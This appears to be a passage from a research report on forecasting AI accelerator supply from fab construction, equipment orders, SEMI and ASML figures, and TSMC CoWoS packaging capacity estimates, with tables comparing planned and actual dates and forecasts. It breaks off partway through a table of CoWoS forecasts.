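A fab shell takes a long time to build but costs much less than the machines that go in it. A company with a shell ready can wait for customers and still open sooner than a rival starting from bare ground. Intel's explicit policy is to build shells early and then decide when to equip them based on product readiness, market conditions and customer commitments, according to eeNews Europe's *Intel sees fall in 2022, pulls back on capex*.

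It can make sense for a company to build a fab shell even if it thinks the building will probably stand empty. Suppose the shell costs $5 billion, the machines cost $15 billion, and the company's cost of capital is 10% a year. Holding an empty shell then costs $500 million a year, while holding a fully equipped but idle fab costs $2 billion. If opening a year sooner would earn an extra $2 billion, holding the shell is worthwhile whenever the chance of demand arriving that year is above 25%.

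A fab can look finished from above long before it is fully operational, as Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona did for more than six years. Tom's Hardware recounts that Intel started construction in 2011, finished the building, including heating and air conditioning, in 2013, and decided in early 2014 not to move in the machines because it was unsure of demand. In 2017, Intel announced $7 billion to equip the fab. The City of Chandler's *Semiconductor Industry Investment Timeline in Chandler* lists it as fully operational only in 2020.

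Chipmakers also install new machines in cleanroom space they already have, as in the refit of TSMC's Fab 15B. Intel's expansion in Ireland does the same, according to Futurum's *Intel Pours €5 Billion into Ireland to Feed the Xeon Surge*.

### Planned and actual opening dates

The table compares the first production date found for each plant with what happened, or with the latest plan as of December 2026. The plants were chosen to include both successes and failures, so the table can't show how common delays are.

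| Plant | First planned production | Actual or latest date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | None |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) | About 1 year |
| TSMC Hsinchu, 2 nm | 2025 | Ramping by May 2026 | 5 months at most |
| TSMC Kaohsiung, 2 nm | First half of 2026 | Ramping by May 2026 | None |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 2024 | Late 2025 | About 1 year |
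| Intel Arizona, Fab 62 | 2024 | Late 2028 (plan) | About 4 years |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (plan) | 5 to 6 years |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab | Second half of 2024 | Early 2027 (plan) | 2 to 2.5 years |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek P5, HBM and other chips | Late 2028 | Not yet due | Unknown |

Five of these are American projects announced by January 2022, with production due by the end of 2025. Only two of them, TSMC's first Arizona fab and Intel's Fab 52, were producing by then, so a forecast based on counting announcements would have been more than double the actual number.

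TSMC's 2 nm plants did much better, but their targets were easier to meet. Their target dates in the table come from a November 2024 Taiwan News report, published when machines were already arriving in Kaohsiung. The other plants' target dates mostly date from their announcement or groundbreaking.

Revised dates were not reliable either. TrendForce reported that Intel had moved its Ohio plant to the end of 2026 and Samsung had moved Taylor to 2025, but both later slipped again. TSMC had postponed its first Arizona fab by a year, but Focus Taiwan dates the start of commercial production there to the fourth quarter of 2024, within the original target year. TSMC also brought the second fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027, which is still later than its first target of 2026.

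Slow construction in the US explains part of the difference. Exyte puts the time from permitting and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the US, compared with about 20 months for a very large fab in Taiwan. Permits and design take at least 14 of the 38 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The gap of about 18 months is too short to account for a delay of five years.

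Demand matters more, and Intel's two newest Arizona fabs are the best evidence. Intel broke ground on both in September 2021 and expected them to be ready in 2024, according to the City of Chandler's *Intel breaks ground on two new semiconductor factories* (2021). One was producing in high volume by late 2025. Intel had finished the other's shell but was only beginning to install production tools in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. The fabs share an owner, location and starting date, but they will probably open about three years apart.

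Intel announced its Ohio project in January 2022 and broke ground eight months later. Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) delayed the first fab to 2030 or 2031 and said construction would continue at a slower pace unless customer demand justified speeding up. Weak demand was not the only cause, as Fortune (2025) also blamed financial concerns and the departure of Intel's chief executive. Work on the site continued despite the delay. Intel had spent $5 billion there by May 2026, according to Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* reported a major new truss in October. Photographs of the site would therefore have shown steady progress even as the opening date slipped by more than five years.

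VerWey's regional average construction times of roughly two years include only plants that reached production by the end of 2020, which leaves out those that stalled or never opened. The averages are therefore too short to use as forecasts for a plant that has just broken ground. The average for American plants also rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

The memory plant in the table has no outcome yet, and the source for its dates is weak. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post based on Korean press reports, gives late 2028 for the first half of P5 and 2029 or 2030 for the second. Together they would process about 600,000 wafers a month, but Samsung could switch them between HBM, ordinary memory, flash storage and foundry chips, so HBM supply would be very uncertain even if both halves opened on time. HBM would get 120,000 wafers a month if it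 took 20% of the total, and 300,000 if it took 50%.

### What "production" meant in Taylor and Chiayi

Some apparent delays and early openings come from loose use of the word "production". In March 2026, TrendForce's *Delay at Samsung’s Taylor Reportedly Slips Mass Production to 2027* (2026) reported that trial operations had begun in Taylor but full production would slip to early 2027. Samsung denied any delay and told SamMobile (2026) that "production in 2026" had always meant being ready for mass production by the end of the year, not mass production itself. The plant had a temporary occupancy certificate for only about 88,000 square feet, a fifth of the cleanroom area in Exyte's example of a large fab.

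In April, Financial News' *Samsung Begins Mass Production at U.S. Taylor Fab* (2026) reported that mass production had "effectively begun". But Samsung held its equipment move-in ceremony that same month, according to Asianet Newsable. In November, Wang's *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (2026) still projected trial runs across the plant for mid-to-late December, so the April report of mass production was at least eight months early.

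Reports differ on how far TSMC's plants in Chiayi have progressed. Officials broke ground on the second phase of the science park there on 12 July 2026. Minister Wu Cheng-wen said that two TSMC plants in the first phase had begun mass production in June, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, counted one plant in mass production and another getting ready. In a Chinese-language article, 赵颖 (Zhao) also wrote that the first phase had started mass production in June, but added that both plants were still installing machines and would reach stable production in 2027.

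TrendForce's earlier report, *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026), explains most of the contradiction. Archaeological remains had delayed Plant 1, so TSMC went ahead with Plant 2. It began installing machines in Plant 2 in the second half of 2025, for production in 2026. It would install machines in Plant 1 in 2026 and reach mass production there in 2027.

By July, TSMC was probably making packages for sale at Plant 2 while still installing machines at Plant 1, which matches Qin and Yang's account. The minister may have counted an initial start at Plant 1 as mass production, or may have been referring to the whole phase. Zhao's "stable production in 2027" fits Plant 1's schedule, though it could also mean the end of the ramp at both plants. TSMC published no statement that would settle the matter.

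TrendForce's sources expected Plant 2 to start with packaging mainly for Apple's next iPhones and only later add the kinds that AI chips need. A forecaster who counted the plant as new CoWoS capacity from the start of mass production in June would therefore have overestimated the supply of accelerators, even with the correct opening date.

The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the original plan for the site was two dedicated CoWoS plants, with the buildings finished by the end of 2026 and mass production starting by 2028. A year later, TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC had brought tool installation forward from the end of 2025 to August, and Taiwan News relayed a forecast that production would begin in the second half of 2025. Rumours followed that TSMC had halted the second plant and sent its equipment to Arizona. TSMC said that its plans in Taiwan had not changed, and TrendForce still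 gave 2028 for both plants. If the June date is right, the first plant opened about 18 months ahead of the official plan and about six months later than the press forecast.

### TSMC's nine building phases

TSMC's construction plans are the most important for AI chips. At its technology symposium in May 2026, the company said it would build nine phases of wafer fabs and packaging plants that year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. A phase is one section of a site, roughly equivalent to a separate fab. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* also gives nine a year for 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, but its figure includes conversions, which may not be visible from outside, as well as new construction.

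Outsiders can check only parts of TSMC's plan. Tom's Hardware lists 11 wafer fab phases that are ramping up, equipped or still under construction, so it isn't clear which nine TSMC counted. Photographs could confirm that work on the second phase in Kumamoto, Japan, has stalled, as the list indicates, but not that TSMC had changed its plans there from 7 nm chips to 3 nm. The list also describes the second Arizona fab as being equipped, although its machines weren't due to arrive for months.

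The stated growth rates are much harder to verify. B.Z. Tien, a TSMC vice president, told the symposium that the company is ramping up 2 nm production at five factories in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung this year, the Taipei Times reported. TSMC expects capacity for 2 nm and its successor, A16, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Two years of such growth would multiply capacity by about 2.9 (1.7²), but TSMC did not give the starting level.

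Tom's Hardware estimates TSMC's 2 nm capacity from older reports that 3 nm capacity reached about 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2023. TSMC said that 2 nm capacity in its first year would be 45% higher than 3 nm capacity was in its first year, which implies 87,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. The estimate rises to about 251,000 by the end of 2028. It would be 210,000 if the 3 nm figure were 50,000, and 293,000 if it were 70,000. Outsiders can count the buildings meant to hold this capacity, but they will need later evidence, such as TSMC's revenue from each process, to learn how much the buildings produce.

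These wafers also won't all become accelerators. Taiwan News expected Apple and AMD to be the first 2 nm customers, and the accelerators now in production mostly use older processes. TSMC expects its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity to grow by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, partly by converting 5 nm lines, which share 85% to 90% of their tools with 3 nm. At that rate, capacity would be 2.4 times as high in 2026 as in 2022. Over the same four years, TSMC expects wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because some accelerators in 2022 used older processes, but most of the increase must come from accelerators getting a larger share of the wafers.

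## Equipment orders and capital spending

Equipment orders are a firmer commitment than construction because a chipmaker may leave a building empty but rarely orders billions of dollars' worth of machines without a plan to use them. Orders can also reveal expansions that involve no new building, such as the refit of TSMC's Fab 15B. However, the public figures record purchases at different stages, and two of the best-known order series no longer exist.

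The table counts back from the first sale of accelerators that contain a new fab's dies. It assumes that the fab follows Fab 18's schedule, that machines arrive 6 to 18 months after the order, and that the chipmaker pays for them in the year they arrive.

| Figure | What it measures | Months before first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | New orders that an equipment maker accepts in a period | 19 to 39 |
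| Backlog | All accepted orders that are not yet sales | 13 to 39 |
| Capital expenditure (capex) guidance | A chipmaker's plan for a year's spending on buildings and machines | 13 to 33 |
| Billings | Machines that an equipment maker invoices in a period | 13 to 21 |
| Installed tools | Machines in place but still awaiting qualification | About 13 |

A machine added to a working production line gives less warning of new supply. If installation and qualification take three months, the extra accelerators go on sale about eight months after the machine arrives.

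Three of these figures are linked by simple arithmetic:

backlog at the end of a period = backlog at the start + bookings − billings

IHS Markit's *Book It* defines both bookings and backlog as orders that a company should turn into revenue within 12 months. The most complex chipmaking machines can take longer, so revenue from one year's orders may be spread over the next two years.

### The book-to-bill ratio

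Investors long judged the equipment industry by its book-to-bill ratio, which is bookings divided by billings. SEMI calculated it every month for companies based in North America, using three-month averages of their worldwide orders and sales. A ratio of 0.91 meant $91 of new orders for every $100 billed (SEMI, 2016).

A book-to-bill ratio below 1 shows only that the backlog is shrinking. If the backlog is large, sales can keep growing for a year or more. The ratio can even rise while business gets worse. Solid State Technology's *North American semiconductor equipment industry posts December 2016 book-to-bill ratio* (2017) shows that the ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.05 in September 2016 because billings fell 13% in a month while orders fell 11%.

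The book-to-bill ratio was a better indicator in 2012. SEMI (2012) reported that it fell from 1.12 in March to 0.93 in June and 0.84 in August. Billings rose until May, then dropped 13% by August. Because SEMI published each figure about three weeks after the month ended, nobody saw a ratio below 1 until July, when billings were already falling. The ratio was still useful for judging whether the decline would continue. According to YCharts' *SEMI North American Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers Book-to-Bill Ratio*, it fell to 0.75 in October and was back at 1.11 by January 2013.

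The book-to-bill ratio looks less reliable over a longer period. SEMI's *Equipment Related Articles*, a list of press releases, gives the ratio for 24 of the 25 months from December 2014 to December 2016. It was below 1 in eight of them. Worldwide equipment sales fell 3% in 2015, then rose 13% in 2016 and 37% in 2017. The lowest ratio of the period, 0.91 in October 2016, wrongly signaled a decline just before the strongest growth.

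The ratio was also slow to show the end of a slump. It was only 0.77 in June 2009, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged book-to-bill ratio*, although average orders had risen 12% since May. Equipment sales more than doubled the following year. Anyone watching orders would have seen the recovery sooner than someone waiting for the ratio to pass 1.

SEMI published its last ratio in January 2017. It said in a notice that some participating companies had changed their reporting because they no longer needed order data for their own analysis. Dan Tracy, who ran SEMI's research and statistics, explained more fully in Semiconductor Engineering's *Rethinking Stats in Manufacturing Equipment* that only a handful of companies were still investing in the most advanced fabs, some machines took over a year to arrive, and buyers could postpone delivery even further. With so few buyers, one large order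 can move the whole ratio.

SEMI kept order data in its subscription report only for packaging and test equipment (SEMI, 2017). It still tracks worldwide billings, but these come much later in a purchase than orders do.

### ASML's orders

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. It is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced processes need. ASML kept publishing its orders for nine years after SEMI stopped. Sterling reported for Reuters in January 2025 that ASML takes about 6 to 18 months to fill an order.

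The table uses figures from ASML (2026). System sales are total sales minus service and upgrades, which ASML doesn't include in bookings.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | €18.9 billion | €28.0 billion |
| System sales | €21.8 billion | €24.5 billion |
| Book-to-bill ratio | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Backlog at year-end | €35.9 billion | €38.8 billion |
| Systems sold, new and used | 418 | 327 |
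| Average revenue per system | €52 million | €75 million |

ASML's system sales rose 12% in 2025, although the 2024 ratio had pointed to a decline. The company started 2025 with a backlog worth almost 18 months of sales at the 2025 rate. A forecast that 2025 system sales would equal 2024 bookings would have been 23% too low.

The same method looks better for 2026. In April, ASML expected total sales of €36 billion to €40 billion for the year, according to Heise's *Lithography systems* (2026). If service and upgrades bring in €2.5 billion every quarter, as they did in the first, system sales will be €26 billion to €30 billion. Bookings in 2025 were in the middle of that range.

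Quarterly bookings were much more erratic. They rose from €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to €7.1 billion in the fourth, probably because of when TSMC placed its orders, Sterling reported. In 2025 they rose from €5.4 billion to €13.2 billion between the same two quarters, while system sales rose only 37%. The €13.2 billion was almost twice analysts' average estimate of €6.85 billion, reported in Bloomberg Law's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026).

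ASML can increase its own production only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, so this surge in orders did not mean that chip output was about to double. Its April guidance implied total sales growth of 10% to 22% in 2026, so many of the new orders lengthened its backlog. Machines ordered in mid-November 2025 should arrive between May 2026 and May 2027. On working production lines, they could add to accelerator sales from early 2027 to early 2028. In new fabs, this could take 5 to 13 months longer.

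In January 2025, ASML announced that it would stop publishing quarterly order figures from 2026. It said the figures were too "lumpy" and caused excessive swings in its share price. It considered its own sales forecasts a better guide because they drew on discussions with chipmakers about their capacity plans. Its experience in 2024 supported this view. *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter* (van Gerven, 2025) describes how an earlier jump in bookings raised expectations that collapsed in October, after which some investors sued. ASML's shares rose more than 30% that year and then lost the entire gain, but its sales matched the forecast it had made in January.

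The argument is convincing for single quarters, but bookings were more useful over longer periods. Sara Russo, an analyst at Bernstein, told Reuters that investors had used average bookings to judge how secure the backlog was for the next year or more. Michael Roeg of Degroof Petercam thought the capex plans of TSMC, Intel and Samsung already provided enough information.

The last quarter of 2025 is evidence against Roeg's view. TSMC published its 2026 spending plan about two weeks before ASML reported its results, but the average analyst estimate of ASML's bookings was still barely half the actual figure. Some of those estimates may have been older than the plan. Even so, a capex total doesn't show which machines a company will buy or when it will order them.

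Outsiders can still estimate annual bookings as long as ASML publishes its year-end backlog. For 2025, system sales plus the increase in the backlog come to €27.3 billion, about 3% below the reported bookings. But outsiders can no longer see when orders arrive during the year or how they are split between logic and memory. Heise noted that ASML now gives this split only for past sales, with memory makers accounting for half in the first quarter of 2026. With the same split for orders, outsiders could have seen up to 18 months in advance whether chipmakers were adding more capacity for processors or for memory.

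### SEMI's equipment forecasts

Every July and December, SEMI forecasts worldwide sales of all chipmaking equipment, including packaging and test machines. Each dated version, or vintage, replaces the previous one. The table shows how the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 changed from each vintage to the next.

| Vintage | 2025 sales | Revision | 2026 sales | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $124 billion | | | |
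| July 2024 | $128 billion | +3% | | |
| December 2024 | $121 billion | −5% | $139 billion | |
| July 2025 | $125.5 billion | +4% | $138.1 billion | −1% |
| December 2025 | $133 billion | +6% | $145 billion | +5% |
| July 2026 | $134.7 billion (actual) | +1% | $165.9 billion | +14% |
| December 2026 | | | $182 billion | +10% |

Later forecasts were not always more accurate. The first forecast for 2025 was 8% too low (SEMI, 2023). The July 2024 forecast was off by 5% (SEMI, 2024), but the December 2024 forecast was off by 10% (SEMI, 2024). Halfway through 2025, the forecast was still 7% too low (SEMI, 2025). The December 2025 forecast for 2026 (SEMI, 2025) has since risen by 26%.

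Memory played a large part in these revisions. Read's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales Forecast to Reach a Record $229 Billion* attributes the July increase to stronger investment in advanced memory, especially for HBM, and in leading-edge logic. The December revision, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Investment Drives SEMI's Semiconductor Equipment Sales Forecast to $279 Billion* (2026), was weighted more heavily towards memory. The forecast for 2026 sales of equipment for DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, rose 19%, from $38.8 billion to $46.1 billion. The forecast for equipment for foundries and other logic chipmakers rose only 3%, to $80.4 billion. Anyone who raised a forecast of processor capacity by 10%, in line with total equipment sales, would have raised it about three times as much as the logic forecast justified.

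Individual suppliers may spot changes before SEMI does. In October 2026, KLA, which makes inspection machines, said it expected spending on wafer fab equipment to exceed $200 billion in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *KLA*). SEMI's July growth rates implied about $175 billion for that year. In December, SEMI forecast $240 billion for all equipment in 2027, which implies about $207 billion for wafer fab equipment if its share of the total stays at the 2026 level.

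SEMI's forecasts for the current year are much more accurate in December than in July. The July forecasts for eight years (2009, 2017 to 2019 and 2022 to 2025) missed by an average of 10%, and seven of them were too low. The December forecasts for nine years (2008, 2009, 2015 to 2018 and 2023 to 2025) missed by an average of 3% and never by more than 6%. If that record holds, the $182 billion figure for 2026 is probably close.

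The worst of those July forecasts came in 2023, when SEMI (2023) expected equipment sales to fall 18.6% to $87.4 billion. They fell only 1%, to $106.3 billion, probably in part because Chinese chipmakers bought heavily ahead of export controls.

#### The 2008 downturn

Most of these examples come from growing markets, where SEMI was usually too cautious, but it was far too optimistic before the 2008 financial crisis. Circuits Assembly's *Following Decline, Semi Equipment to Grow 18% in '06* (2006) reported a forecast of $44.1 billion for 2008. A year later, LoPiccolo's *SEMI slashes three-year growth forecast* (2007) reported that SEMI had cut its growth forecasts but still expected gains of 6.5% in 2008 and 4.4% in 2009.

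Sales instead fell 31% in 2008 to $29.5 billion and another 46% in 2009 to $15.9 billion, as Evertiq's *Sales of semiconductor manufacturing equipment declined 46% in 2009* (2010) shows. The growth rates SEMI forecast in 2007 implied sales of about $45 billion in 2009, nearly three times the actual figure. SEMI had based its forecast on interviews with leading equipment suppliers, who did not foresee the collapse even though they knew their own order books.

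SEMI also underestimated the depth of the slump once it had begun. In December 2008 it expected equipment sales to fall 21% in 2009, according to Circuits Assembly's *Semi Gear Sales to Fall 28% in 2008* (2008). It then underestimated the recovery. Its forecasts of growth for 2010 were 47%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Mid year hope from SEMI* (2009), and 53%, according to Circuits Assembly's *Worldwide Semi Gear Sales to Grow 53% in 2010* (2009). SEMI (2011) reported actual growth of 148%.

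The next table compares four December forecasts for the following year with two naive alternatives. One assumes sales will stay at the level SEMI expected for the current year, and the other repeats the current year's growth rate.

| Year forecast | SEMI's forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change | Skill against repeated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $24.4 billion | $15.9 billion | 0.43 | −0.34 |
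| 2010 | $24.5 billion | $39.5 billion | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 2025 | $121 billion | $134.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2026 | $145 billion | $182 billion (latest forecast) | 0.24 | −0.20 |

SEMI's forecasts beat the no-change forecast in all four cases. They clearly beat a forecast that repeated the previous year's growth rate only for 2010, when the market turned up after falling the year before. Four cases are too few to measure SEMI's skill precisely, but they suggest that it predicts the direction of the market better than the size of the change.

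SEMI's forecast of equipment sales can also get the direction wrong, even in a mild downturn. SEMI (2018) forecast 7.7% growth for 2019, but by the middle of that year SEMI (2019) expected an 18.4% fall. Sales fell 7% (SEMI, 2020).

### From equipment spending to wafer capacity

Even a perfect forecast of equipment sales would not be a forecast of chip output. Chip sales fell only 9% in 2009, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010), while equipment sales fell 46%. Chipmakers had bought far fewer new machines, but they could still use the old ones. Equipment spending therefore has to be converted into an addition to existing capacity:

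new capacity = equipment spending × share installed × share that adds wafers ÷ cost per unit of capacity

Equipment cost per unit of capacity is the hardest part to estimate from public figures. One approach is to divide the equipment cost of a complete fab by its capacity. Exyte's figures imply that machines account for about $15 billion of the cost of a $20 billion fab. If those machines can process 25,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, the equipment for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity costs $300 million to $600 million.

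Another way to estimate TSMC's equipment spending is from its 2026 capex plan, which has a midpoint of $54 billion. SEMI expects chipmakers to spend $149 billion on equipment for 300 mm fabs in 2026 and $47.5 billion on construction, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). Equipment therefore accounts for about 76% of the combined spending. If TSMC spent the same share of its budget on equipment, that would be $41 billion.

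Suppose that half to three-quarters of this money buys 2 nm machines. If TSMC has capacity for 87,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, its target of 70% annual growth means adding 61,000 in 2027 and 104,000 in 2028. The machines then cost $340 million to $500 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity if they provide the 2027 increase, and $200 million to $300 million if they provide the 2028 increase. A one-year error in the lead time therefore changes the estimated cost by a factor of 1.7.

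The estimates range from $200 million to $600 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. At $400 million, $1 billion of machines adds 2,500 wafers a month. With 25 sets of dies per wafer, a die yield of 75% and a packaging yield of 96%, those wafers could supply 540,000 accelerators a year. The full range of estimates gives 360,000 to 1.08 million accelerators a year. These figures don't account for idle machines or shortages of packaging and memory.

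At the middle figure, SEMI's $80.4 billion for foundry and logic equipment would be enough for 43 million accelerators a year if every machine added new wafer capacity and all that capacity went to accelerators. Much of the money goes to replacement machines and equipment for other chips, so a forecaster needs evidence of the accelerator share before using the industry total.

#### Prices, upgrades and stockpiles

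Changes in price and product mix can make spending rise faster than capacity. ASML sold 22% fewer systems in 2025 than in 2024, but its average revenue per system rose 44%. A larger share of expensive EUV machines probably explains most of that increase. Machine counts are also an imperfect measure of capacity, because a new EUV machine and a used machine of an older type contribute very different amounts to a fab.

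Equipment spending also goes to technology upgrades, which don't necessarily increase wafer output. In the recovery from the 2009 slump, Gartner expected upgrades to account for most equipment spending until at least mid-2010, according to SiliconIndia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops 46 Percent in 2009*.

Some upgrades add wafer capacity that does not appear in order figures. ASML sells improvements that let installed machines process more wafers per hour, but it leaves this revenue out of both bookings and the number of systems sold. It reports the revenue with service, in a category that brought in €8.2 billion in 2025.

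Stockpiling also raises equipment billings without immediately adding capacity. A chipmaker that fears export controls may buy machines before it has anywhere to install them, and some may stay in storage for years.

Together, these effects can cut the capacity added by equipment spending by about half. At $400 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, $10 billion of equipment should add 25,000 wafers a month. If a fifth of the machines go into storage, 30% of the rest only upgrade existing lines, and prices are 10% higher, the same $10 billion in billings adds only 12,700.

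### Packaging tools

Packaging equipment sales need to be tracked separately because the industry total barely reflects them. SEMI expects assembly and packaging equipment sales to reach $7.7 billion in 2026, about 4% of all equipment sales. If they doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by only 4%, even though a packaging shortage can limit production of every accelerator.

The category also covers packaging for all kinds of chips, not only AI accelerators. It may leave out some of the equipment CoWoS needs, since TSMC makes interposers from silicon wafers and SEMI probably counts many of the machines used for this as wafer fab equipment. The direction of the forecast is still informative. SEMI raised its 2026 figure for packaging equipment by 15% between July and December, more than it raised the total.

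Packaging tools usually arrive sooner than lithography machines. In July 2026, suppliers reported lead times of at least seven to nine months (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Some were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders, and the delay raised fears of price cuts and late deliveries. A tool ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and waiting another three months to order would move that to between May and July.

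TSMC's second packaging plant in Chiayi probably took 6 to 12 months to go from its first machines to mass production. On that schedule, with two more months for packaging and final testing, the first accelerators would go on sale 15 to 23 months after the machines were ordered. A packaging plant already in operation could add machines faster.

These lead times determine when TSMC must order tools for its expansion. If delivery takes seven months and installation and qualification take six, TSMC would have to order the first tools by the end of November 2026 for a new plant to start production by the end of 2027. If delivery takes nine months and installation and qualification take 12, the deadline would have been the end of March 2026, more than three months before suppliers were reported to be waiting for their share of the orders.

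## Reported packaging and memory capacity

The packaging figure forecasters quote most often is TSMC's monthly capacity for CoWoS wafers. Packaging starts only about eight weeks before an accelerator is sold, so current capacity gives little advance warning. Most published figures are instead forecasts of capacity at the end of the current year or of one of the next two.

### Where the CoWoS figures come from

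TSMC announces growth rates for its CoWoS capacity but not the number of wafers. In 2023 it said it would double capacity in 2024. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) then relayed a report from UDN, a Taiwanese news group, that capacity would rise further, to 35,000 wafers a month, but TSMC did not comment.

A growth rate is hard to use without a starting level. TSMC said in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow 90% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to the Taipei Times. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites Reuters for a rate of more than 80%. Over five years, capacity would grow 25-fold at 90% a year and 19-fold at 80%.

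TSMC's stated growth rates can also be far too low. AnandTech reported that in 2024 TSMC planned to expand capacity by over 60% a year until at least 2026. Capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, so 60% annual growth would bring it to 53,000 to 66,000 by the end of 2026, about half of recent estimates.

Equipment suppliers know more because TSMC has to tell them how many machines it will need. By October 2024, TSMC had given them its requirements for 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reported that in early 2026 suppliers received an estimate for 2027.

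Machine orders don't give an exact date for new capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) described new orders in March 2024 for delivery in the fourth quarter, and suggested that capacity might pass 40,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. That schedule left little time to install and qualify the machines. Suppliers may also disclose less. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's supply chain was under a gag order.

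Brokers also forecast capacity from their own research. KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026) raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers a month after "checks" suggested that TSMC would make room for CoWoS in a plant meant for another packaging process. According to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*, Morgan Stanley raised its CoWoS forecast in November 2025 because it believed that TSMC had decided to add 20,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity for Nvidia and that packaging would have to expand to match.

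Several outlets often publish the same estimate, so matching articles may be only one piece of evidence. In May 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC's Advanced Packaging Capacity Fully Booked by NVIDIA and AMD* (2024) relayed figures from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. TweakTown's *TSMC to expand advanced packaging capacity at 3 plants* gave the same numbers but attributed them to "industry estimates". TechSpot repeated the October 2024 figures from the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ.

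Even current CoWoS capacity can be uncertain. In September 2023, TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* put it at 150,000 to 300,000 units a year. If those units are wafers, that is 12,500 to 25,000 a month, while other reports that year put capacity at 8,000 wafers a month.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Nobody outside TSMC can check a forecast against an official count, so the figures used as outcomes are also estimates. Epoch AI uses ranges of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month for the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. All three match the figures in Nenni's forum post *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The post dates from about the end of 2024 and marks its 2025 figure as an estimate, so the figure used as the 2025 outcome was originally a forecast.

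In July 2026, equipment makers put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at a little over 30,000 wafers per month for 2024 and 70,000 for 2025, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a DIGITIMES story. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimated 130,000 for the end of 2026.

Forecasts varied widely from the start. Two 2023 Tom's Hardware articles, *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* and *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*, relayed different DIGITIMES figures for the end of 2024. In *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023), TrendForce expected advanced packaging capacity to grow by only 30% to 40% in 2024. Two months later, JPMorgan's forecast, reported in TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023), was much higher.

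The table also includes the following forecasts:

- From 2024, it has TrendForce's own estimate, reposted on TechPowerUp, along with Chen and Shen, in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, Wccftech and TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024).
- From 2025 and 2026, it has TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025), a June 2025 forecast by DIGITIMES, and JPMorgan's figure in Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026).

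Figures are in thousands of wafers a month. The percentages compare the midpoint of each forecast with the midpoint of the later estimate. The table leaves out repeated figures.

| Date | Reported by | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tom's Hardware | 11 (−24%) | 20 (−47%) | | |
| 2023 | Tom's Hardware | | 14.5–16.6 (−59%) | | |
| June 2023 | TrendForce | 12 (−17%) | | | |
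| August 2023 | TrendForce | | 28–30 (−23%) | | |
| November 2023 | TrendForce | | 35 (−7%) | | |
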